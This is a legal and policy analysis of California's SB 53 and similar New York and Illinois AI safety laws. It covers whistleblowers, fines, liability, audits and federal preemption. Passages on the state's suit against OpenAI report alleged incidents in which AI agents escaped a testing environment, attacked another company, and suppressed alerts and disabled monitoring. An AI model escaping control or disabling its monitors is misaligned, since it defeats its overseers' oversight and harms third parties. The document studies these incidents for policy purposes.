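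Cora has the least protection, although she knows more about the danger than Ben does. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but Cora's contract lasts only three months. This gap matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior.

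Now suppose Merrow's framework had promised an outside review before any such release, and Merrow skipped the review. That violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects Ben if he reports it, but Cora's position does not change. Ben can also report it to the Office of Emergency Services, since the general law covers reports to any government agency.

Ben's protection in this second version may be the most valuable thing SB 53 does for whistleblowers, and it comes mostly from the act's other provisions. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law, so an employee who reported it could not rely on section 1102.5. That section now protects any employee who reports a failure to follow the framework, a misleading safety claim or an incident that the company failed to disclose.

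The law protects an employee who has reasonable cause, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. For example, an OpenAI employee who reasonably believed that the company had to file an incident report after the Hugging Face breach could have told the state that it had not done so. The law would have protected that employee even though officials later decided that no report was due.

### Wider protection in other laws

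SB 1047 would have protected all three people in the first version of the story. It covered every ordinary employee and corporate officer, along with contractors and unpaid advisors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". Nearly the same phrase now limits who SB 53 covers, but in SB 1047 it applied only to the contractors and advisors. Staff of a developer's contractors could also have used the developer's internal reporting channel.

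SB 1047 would have covered reports that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It would also have let the attorney general publish a complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if that served the public interest. SB 53 lets officials share a whistleblower's report within government but gives them no comparable power to publish one.

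The San Francisco Public Press slightly overstates the case in concluding that SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 "on every measure". SB 1047's ban on retaliation covered reports to the attorney general and the labor commissioner, while SB 53's also covers reports to federal authorities and managers. Unlike SB 1047's whistleblower section, SB 53 also states the burden of proof for reports of danger.

The Illinois law copies California's definition of a covered employee, but the definition does much less harm there, mainly because the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* leaves in place a general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It requires neither a violation nor a minimum number of deaths, so it would protect Ben. Covered employees will also be able to report to the state's emergency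 management agency from 1 January 2027, when the new act's protections begin. The act's whistleblower section omits California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the March 2026 amendment removed one, and an article in the National Law Review attributes employee protections to the law that Governor Hochul first signed. Both probably describe an earlier version of the bill, since legislators cut the section before passing the bill in June 2025.

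The lack of whistleblower provisions in New York's AI law hurts workers less than it seems to, because the amended act preserves their rights under other laws. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when no law is broken. Ben and Cora would therefore be better off working in New York than in California, where many of the leading companies are based.

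| Could they safely report a danger if no law was broken? | Ana, evaluator | Ben, engineer on another team | Cora, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California now | Yes | Probably not | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How SB 53 lost its contractors

The governor's working group recommended in June 2025 that the state protect contractors and third parties as well as employees. Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The whistleblower provisions caused little open conflict at first, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition. By July, when the bill had grown to include safety frameworks, a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and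 the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups also opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

The 2 September version of the bill still covered contractors, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The Legislature's analysis of the 5 September version lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. Amendments in the same few days also restricted coverage to employees with safety responsibilities and excluded dangers from lawful activity by the federal government.

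Who asked for these changes is not public. Scott Wiener's staff acknowledged that the senator had talked to TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, his office declined to name those involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct correspondence with him.

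### Whether the protection is an illusion

The critics include groups that supported early drafts. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, called the narrower coverage concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a danger would cause. The San Francisco Public Press argues that SB 53 mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, while federal aviation, car and railroad laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

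The criticism of who is covered is sound, but the claim about timing rests on a misreading of the law. The definition of a critical safety incident, which requires harm in three of its four categories, determines whose job qualifies for protection, not what they may report. A covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt, and may report a violation even if it harms no one. Wiener was therefore right to say in November 2025 that the law protects reports made "before or after" the harm.

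Rosenberg also overstates the burden, since the law requires only reasonable cause. Yet an evaluator deciding whether to risk her career cannot know how a judge will apply a threshold of more than 50 casualties to an unmeasured danger, so she may stay silent even when the law would have protected her.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing as a compromise. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more of them would misuse the law, and companies could lose trade secrets or suffer public attacks. The point about trade secrets is weak, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public and exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and adding contractors would not have changed either rule.

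Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more serious. Someone who expects to be fired could file a report first, and if a court found that the report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would face the high burden of proof. But the employee would still need reasonable cause for the report, and companies in other dangerous industries already manage with wider protection. The legislature could also have kept SB 1047's compromise, which covered contractors only if they worked on the risk.

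Ana has stronger protection than California gave her before 2026, when the general whistleblower law did not cover reports of dangers that broke no law. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such a danger, so she might keep her job but fail to stop the release.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary, with names removed, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will provide the first official figures on how employees use these protections. The summary need not count complaints made only inside a company, or reports from people like Ben who rely on section 1102.5. A low number could therefore mean that employees saw few dangers, that few of those who saw them qualified for protection, or that those who qualified were afraid to report.

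## Penalties, lawsuits and the liability that remains

If a whistleblower or watchdog shows that a large developer broke SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to fine the company up to $1 million per violation. Whether that is too little depends on what the fine is for, and people often confuse three kinds of payment. A company may pay the state a fine for breaking a disclosure rule, even if nobody was harmed, or a larger penalty because its violation did harm. It may also have to compensate the people it injured.

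### Fines for broken rules and penalties for harm

SB 53 provides only for fines. A court can impose one when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, does not report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity but cannot exceed $1 million, even if the violation leads to a disaster. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a start-up that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

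Illinois and New York cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature originally chose $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047's largest penalties would have been 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. They applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that failed to publish a document without causing harm or such a threat would not have faced them. SB 53's fine for that failure is tougher than SB 1047's would have been.

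Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. California's law omits SB 1047's penalties tied to harm and the power it gave the attorney general to seek damages under the act. Victims did not lose a right to sue, because both bills left their existing rights in place and neither created a new one.

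### What breaking a promise would cost

Suppose a company called Calder has $8 billion in annual revenue and spent $400 million on computing power to train its newest model. Its framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. The test would delay the release by two weeks, which would cost Calder $28 million in profit. Calder skips the test and releases the model.

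The expected fine is the maximum fine multiplied by the probability that the state discovers the violation and wins in court. The table assumes that the court imposes the maximum and, for SB 1047, that the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat.

| Law | Maximum fine | 5% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; first violation in Illinois or under New York's amended law | $1 million | $50,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
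| Later violation in Illinois or under New York's amended law | $3 million | $150,000 | $750,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| New York's 2025 text, first violation | $10 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| New York's 2025 text, later violation | $30 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | $40 million | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
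| SB 1047, later violation | $120 million | $6 million | $30 million | $60 million | $120 million |

Calder takes in $1 million about every 66 minutes. If it cared only about these sums, it would skip the test under SB 53 even if it were certain to be caught. It would also have skipped the test under New York's original fine for a first violation. Under SB 1047, the expected penalty would have outweighed the $28 million only if the chance of paying it exceeded 70% for a first violation, or about 23% for a later one.

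The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. If that chance is 5%, New York's original $10 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000. A $1 million fine has the same expected cost if audits raise the chance to 50%. Illinois kept the low fine but added audits, which could deter more violations than a fine ten times larger that the state rarely has the evidence to impose.

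The example leaves out several things that could raise the cost. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. Calder's skipped test might also make its release report misleading, which would be a second violation, and Calder might skip the test again for its next five models. Customers, investors and safety staff might leave over a proven breach. A lawsuit would also force Calder to hand over internal documents, which could hurt it more than the fine. But a court could impose much less than the maximum. Many companies also obey the law without making this calculation, so the example shows how weak the financial incentive is, but not how often companies will break their frameworks.

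### The older law that still applies

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines. A hospital shut down by an AI-run cyberattack cannot sue for them or claim compensation under SB 53. But by its terms, the act adds to the duties in other laws and does not limit existing rights or remedies. Companies therefore remain subject to negligence and consumer-protection law.

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Negligence law sets no minimum number of victims, so one injured patient can sue over harm far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

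California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so if Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the cost of investigating the July breach, it might have to prove damage to its property or rely on another kind of claim. Lawsuits also compensate victims poorly and deter companies least in the largest disasters, the kind SB 53 was written to address, because no company can pay more than it has. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed in November, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

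California's main consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can seek court orders, the return of money and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. These penalties can add up when a company repeats a misleading claim many times. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations of this law and a related advertising statute.

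California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. The attorney general could argue that a breach of SB 53 is such a practice and ask a judge to order the company to stop, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section does not mention. Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property might try the same argument. Courts have often allowed this for statutes that give private parties no right to sue, but the argument is untested for SB 53.

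### Industry custom and reasonable care

AI companies facing a negligence claim will probably argue that they did what their competitors did. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision, is the classic answer to that argument. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had heard the storm warnings by radio and taken shelter.

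Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, so the defendants were following industry custom, but Judge Learned Hand found them liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The court, rather than the industry, set the standard of care, and it required radios because they were cheap and would have warned the crews.

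The decision came from maritime law and does not bind California's courts, but California's standard jury instructions also let jurors consider custom without treating it as decisive. If every leading AI company tested dangerous models in poorly sealed environments, a jury could still find the practice careless. The victim would need to show that a better precaution was available at a reasonable cost, as the radio was in 1928. That may be harder to show for AI because experts disagree about which safeguards work.

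### A published framework as evidence

Suppose an extortionist uses Calder's untested model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family could use Calder's framework to show that the company had foreseen such attacks and considered an outside test a sensible and practical precaution. Courts commonly admit a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though not as conclusive proof. The family would still have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and led Calder to prevent it.

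SB 53 might also help the family. In California, violating a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect that kind of victim. Calder would argue that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, not protect hospital patients. That argument is strong if Calder only published a document late, but weaker if it broke a safety promise, because the act requires companies to follow their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A court might also decide that an attack with one victim is outside the act's purpose.

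Now suppose Calder had run the test and the laboratory had found nothing. The framework would then help Calder by showing that the company had planned for the danger and kept its promise. But following a safety law is not usually a complete defence to negligence, and the family could argue that the framework itself was careless. If four competitors required two independent tests and Calder required one, their published frameworks would support that argument. If the frameworks were not published, the family might have to win access to internal documents to make that comparison.

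SB 53 already gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to use against them. But vagueness hurts a company's defense in a negligence case, because a statement that "senior staff considered the risks" is weaker evidence of care than a record of a specific test.

Frameworks also matter in deception cases. An article in the National Law Review warns AI companies that courts are examining the gap between what companies tell users and what they know internally. Consumer-protection law alone gives a company a reason to say little about safety, because it cannot easily mislead people about a policy it never described. SB 53 makes it harder to stay quiet by requiring large developers to describe their safeguards, which the state can then compare with what they did.

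### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, brought the first major test of the older laws after the Hugging Face breach. His office opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

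On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies.

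The complaint describes the breach as part of a pattern. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint lists other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

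Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The complaint and OpenAI's published chronology differ on how the company learned it had lost control, which could matter for the claims about monitoring. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The chronology instead attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own security alert. In both versions, the agents attacked another company unnoticed for several days, but the second is better for OpenAI because its own monitoring eventually worked.

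Boone reports that Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Bonta is also seeking the return of money that people and organizations lost, as well as $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Returning lost money resembles compensation, but it would not pay anyone for an injury.

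OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Under the principle in *The T.J. Hooper*, other labs having the same problem would not excuse OpenAI, although it could suggest that no reliable solution was available. The published reports are a good answer to the charge of secrecy about the July breach, but not to the complaint about the other incidents, because the independent investigators examined only a few weeks.

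On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has barely begun, and there was no public report of a ruling by 6 December, so these claims remain allegations.

### Whether Bonta used SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, a condition that endangers or seriously disturbs a community. It does not cite SB 53, and neither Boone nor Smalley reports a claim under it. That doesn't rule out such a claim, because Bonta could include a breach of SB 53 among the unlawful practices he alleges under the Unfair Competition Law.

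Some of the allegations would fall under SB 53. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its frontier AI framework, breaking them violated the act. Its assurances about secure testing might also count as misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk. But Bonta would have to tie those statements to SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could use the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither a link to catastrophic risk nor proof that a company meant to deceive.

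The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing its dangers. Bonta's theory also involves a known danger, but lead paint was already in people's homes. He must persuade a court that unsafe testing inside a company creates a comparable danger to the public.

### What the suit implies about SB 53

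Supporters of SB 53 can argue that the suit shows older law covering what the act leaves out. Legislators left the state's other powers intact, so they did not need to put every duty and remedy into one act. Bonta did not have to wait for 50 casualties or find a broken promise in a framework before suing, and he can ask for changes that a $1 million fine would not produce. In November 2025 he had joined 35 other attorneys general in opposing federal preemption of state AI laws. In California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), his office said states must be free to use existing laws as well as write new ones.

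Other states have acted without a law like SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The state claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other things, and seeks damages, plus penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states had sued over similar harms before Bonta filed his case. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

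These cases also weaken the argument for SB 53, because they show that a state can sue an AI company without it. The critics' best evidence is the number of incidents. Under SB 53, California is supposed to learn when a developer loses control of a model, yet Bonta says he learned of more than 80 such events through his investigation and still lacks the details. Most losses of control that hurt nobody fall outside the act's reporting duty, so the state had to subpoena the information, which takes longer and makes the resistance that Bonta describes more likely.

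Older law also gives companies less guidance. A developer can tell from SB 53 that it must publish a framework, but it cannot know in advance whether a judge will consider its test environment "unfair" or a nuisance. A court may take years to decide, while companies release new models every few months. If Bonta wins, the judgment could set a standard for safe testing that the legislature never wrote. If he loses, other companies may conclude that they are largely not liable for their internal tests until somebody gets hurt.

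OpenAI would have only a weak argument that SB 53 reflects the legislature's decision to leave such testing alone. California courts let another statute defeat a claim under the Unfair Competition Law only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither, and its clause about cumulative duties suggests that other laws still apply.

If the courts accept Bonta's claims, the suit supports the view that older law can fill much of the enforcement gap. It also supports the critics on information, because SB 53's reporting duty did not give the state the facts it needed. Neither point settles whether the duty to follow a framework is useful, because that duty may play little part in the case.

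A separate allegation would test the duty more directly. In September, the watchdog group the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Bonta would need to show only that OpenAI's framework required the assessments and that the company had not published them. The fine would be small, but a win would establish that a court will hold a developer to its own framework.

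## The argument that the laws lock in a floor

Even if no court ever rules on a developer's framework, supporters of the laws can point to something that companies can no longer undo on their own. California made compulsory a set of practices that companies could previously drop at will, and later legislators can build on that minimum. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Companies find it harder to abandon a legal duty than a promise.
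2. Other states adopt the same rule.
3. Legislators or regulators can raise it later.
4. It survives action by the federal government.

If companies could escape the duty, or Congress removed it, there would be no floor. How much protection the floor gives depends partly on how far it spreads and grows.

### Companies cannot end the duty alone

By the summer of 2026, the four leading American developers had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, without needing anyone's permission. To escape California's legal duty to publish and follow a framework, a company would have to persuade the state's legislature and governor to repeal it, or win in court or in Congress. The duty also continues if a company's new leaders disagree with what their predecessors promised.

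Legislatures can abandon duties too, as New York's did when it repealed its release ban. SB 53 is probably safer from repeal, partly because complying costs developers little. The largest developers were already writing frameworks and reports on their models, so repeal would save them little money and bring them bad publicity. A company would have much more reason to fight a rule that had stopped a profitable release.

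The premise therefore holds for the duty itself, but not for the safeguards inside a framework, which a company can still rewrite.

### Three states with one core rule

Just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, New York and Illinois had both enacted nearly the same core duties. Illinois's bill, SB 315, met little resistance. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and the House also approved it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the sponsorship as broadly bipartisan and dates the final legislative text to 29 May.

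Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, despite what Levi and colleagues call the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for a national one. The Daily Herald reported that he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling".

The spread of these laws beyond California brings in few new companies, because the large developers already offer their models across the country. But if California repealed SB 53, those developers would still have similar duties under the New York and Illinois laws. The three states' attorneys general could also each sue a developer over the same broken promise. Once all three laws are fully in force, a company could in principle face fines totaling $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one.

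States that copy a law also copy its mistakes. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California but kept its definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts under their laws as it did under California's.

### What Illinois's law requires, and when

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Much like New York, the state also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every year and pay for the law's administration. A smaller addition requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which could help researchers compare many reports without copying them out by hand.

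The Illinois General Assembly postponed only the framework and the audit to 2028. The statute sets no later date for release reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk or the ban on misleading statements, so these should begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists only the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties as beginning that month.

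For a year, a large developer's release report in Illinois must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A company that already has a California framework can use it.

#### Who the auditor is

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result.

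These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The act does not provide for a state agency to license auditors or approve the developer's choice, and a developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. There are so few large developers that an auditor could lose a large part of its business if one client left.

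#### What the auditor sees and publishes

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may require the auditor to work on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but make it harder for the auditor to check its conclusions later or defend them if the developer disagrees.

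The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, so they would presumably need a subpoena to see the rest.

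The act sets no time limit for an audit. Since the framework and the audit become mandatory on the same day, the first published results may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The statute also limits the audit to one section, which contains the rules on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor who discovered an unreported incident would therefore have to mention it only if it bore on something in the audited section, such as a promise in the company's framework.

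### Whether an audit raises the standard

Suppose Pell and Orrin are two large developers in 2029. In its framework, Pell promises three outside tests of every model, each with at least four weeks' access. For its newest model, Pell completes two properly but gives the third laboratory only three weeks. Orrin promises in its framework that senior staff will consider outside testing where appropriate. Its senior staff discuss testing for ten minutes, record the discussion and decide against it.

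Pell's auditor may have to report a material deviation, while Orrin's can report full compliance even though no outsider tested its model. Someone who read only the two summaries would probably conclude that Orrin was more careful.

The law does not require Orrin's auditor to correct that impression. The auditor's recommendations concern how to ensure compliance, and Orrin has complied. The auditor could volunteer an opinion about the missing tests, but a company that expected such criticism could hire a different auditor.

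The audit can still improve what companies do. An auditor can tell whether Pell gave the third laboratory three weeks or four, which an outsider cannot learn from public documents. A company that expects a yearly check of its records is less likely to skip a promised test. The review of internal controls may also reveal that a safety team has no real power to enforce the framework, even if nobody has broken it yet.

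Audits might also make frameworks somewhat clearer, because an auditor needs evidence that the company kept its promises, and vague promises are hard to verify. But companies may instead remove precise promises that could produce an embarrassing finding, and the statute does not prevent this.

The Illinois audit therefore brings developers' conduct closer to their frameworks without making the frameworks stricter. It would raise the standard only if combined with minimum rules for what a framework must contain. Senator Gounardes's bill in New York would provide such rules, as would the state-set baseline that Newsom's office recommended in November.

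### California's attempts to raise the floor

California's legislators have taken a more cautious approach to auditing. SB 813 would provide for credentialed auditors whom developers could choose to use, and AB 1405 would provide for a registry of AI auditors. Neither bill would require developers to undergo an audit, but they could help with a problem in Illinois, which requires a competent auditor but gives companies no list of people who qualify.

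The two bills would help only if companies wanted audits or another law required them. A developer with good controls might hire a credentialed auditor to impress customers, but one with something to hide could decline. Voluntary audits could still build up the profession before audits became compulsory, which matters because Illinois will need several capable auditors at once in 2028.

The executive branch has gone further. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 set 16 November as the deadline for recommendations, and two days later his office called for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards. OpenAI, whatever its motives, had called for a stronger SB 53 in August. These proposals won't change anyone's duties until the legislature acts.

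California senators introduced new AI bills on 7 December. The package would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that unsafe systems have emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" on the technology.

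The shutdown plans resemble a duty in SB 1047, while the moratorium would go beyond anything in that bill. Both proposals are at the earliest stage. SB 53 lost its protection for contractors and several detailed disclosure rules in the legislature, so the package is better evidence of what California's politicians now want than of what they will enact.

### Whether the law's design caused the growth

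SB 53 has its own process for expanding the law, through official summaries of incidents and yearly recommendations on its definitions. But the first summaries and recommendations are not due until 1 January 2027, so none of the proposals made in 2026 can have come from that process.

The Hugging Face breach cannot explain Illinois's audit requirement either. Legislators had approved the requirement by the end of May, and Pritzker signed it three days before the breach began. The release of Mythos in April may have influenced legislators, but the timing alone does not prove that. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 did not inspire either bill.

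The argument that the breach was a cause is much stronger for events after July. OpenAI asked for a stronger law the month after its own models attacked another company. The governor's recommendations and the December bills came after months of hearings and investigations. The sponsors of a federal bill made the connection openly. The July press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office included a statement that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week".

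SB 53 also helped by giving Illinois a text to copy, which let legislators there concentrate on what to add. When a state official said at the August hearing that the breach did not qualify for reporting, legislators could look up SB 53's definition and see which words to change. If California had had no reporting law, they would first have had to agree that companies should report incidents at all.

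Yet legislators don't need to pass a weak law before writing a stronger one. Congress had no frontier safety statute to amend, but in July members of the House produced a bill with outside verifiers and emergency powers that California's law lacks. They had circulated a draft in June, so the breach did not inspire the whole bill. They did, however, borrow much of their wording from the states.

The best explanation is that incidents created most of the political pressure, with SB 53 providing a convenient text. This supports a weaker premise than the argument requires. The floor can rise, but nothing in the law makes it do so, and it could stay where it is in a year without a conspicuous incident. New York's new office may be an exception because it has rulemaking power.

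### Federal pressure so far

The federal government has tried several times to displace state AI laws but has not displaced SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the main attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

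Newsom's office responded the same day with *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), which lists the state's frontier AI law among those under threat.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. It might argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak against their will. The second argument is more plausible for duties to publish than for confidential incident reports, so a court could strike down part of the act and leave the rest. The broadband penalty instead makes it more expensive for a state to keep its law.

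States kept enacting frontier AI laws despite the order, though federal pressure may have led them to choose lighter rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Hochul signed the final New York text a week later. Illinois followed in July.

#### The White House accord

The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from companies through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

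On paper, the voluntary accord brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. It may also show that audits are practical, which would weaken a common objection to making them compulsory. But companies can leave the accord, and the six that joined do not include Microsoft, which Brookings counts among the developers covered by SB 53. The accord does not displace state law. Its effect is more likely to be political, because companies could cite it to argue that Congress or the states should leave auditing to them.

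### How a floor becomes a ceiling

The same federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling, depending on whether it lets states go further. Suppose Congress copies SB 53 word for word and adds that states may enforce stricter laws. Developers nationwide would then have SB 53's duties as a minimum. If Congress instead barred states from imposing any other duty on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk, Californians would notice little difference at first, but other states would lose any further duties they had added.

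| State rule | Federal copy of SB 53 as a floor | Federal copy of SB 53 as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| California's framework duty | Continues | Federal duty with the same content replaces it |
| New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Continues | Companies get 15 days |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Begins in 2028 | Never begins |
| State-set safety standards proposed in New York and California | Legislatures may adopt them | States may not adopt them |

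The greater loss would come later, when a state legislature could not respond to another breach by broadening the definition of an incident and would have to wait for Congress to act. A company content with SB 53's present duties might therefore prefer a federal law that copied them to no law at all, since the federal law would also protect it from stricter state laws.

SB 53 makes it easier to write a federal law that displaces state rules. CSIS suggests that the modest state laws could serve as a blueprint for one. The features that helped SB 53 spread, such as its closeness to existing practice, also make it an acceptable template for a Congress that wants to require no more than SB 53 does. States also displace local rules this way. California and Illinois both bar their own cities from regulating frontier AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

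#### Accepting a federal rule voluntarily

SB 53's option to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule is much less dangerous. It covers only incident reporting, and California decides which federal rules are good enough. A developer that chooses a federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53.

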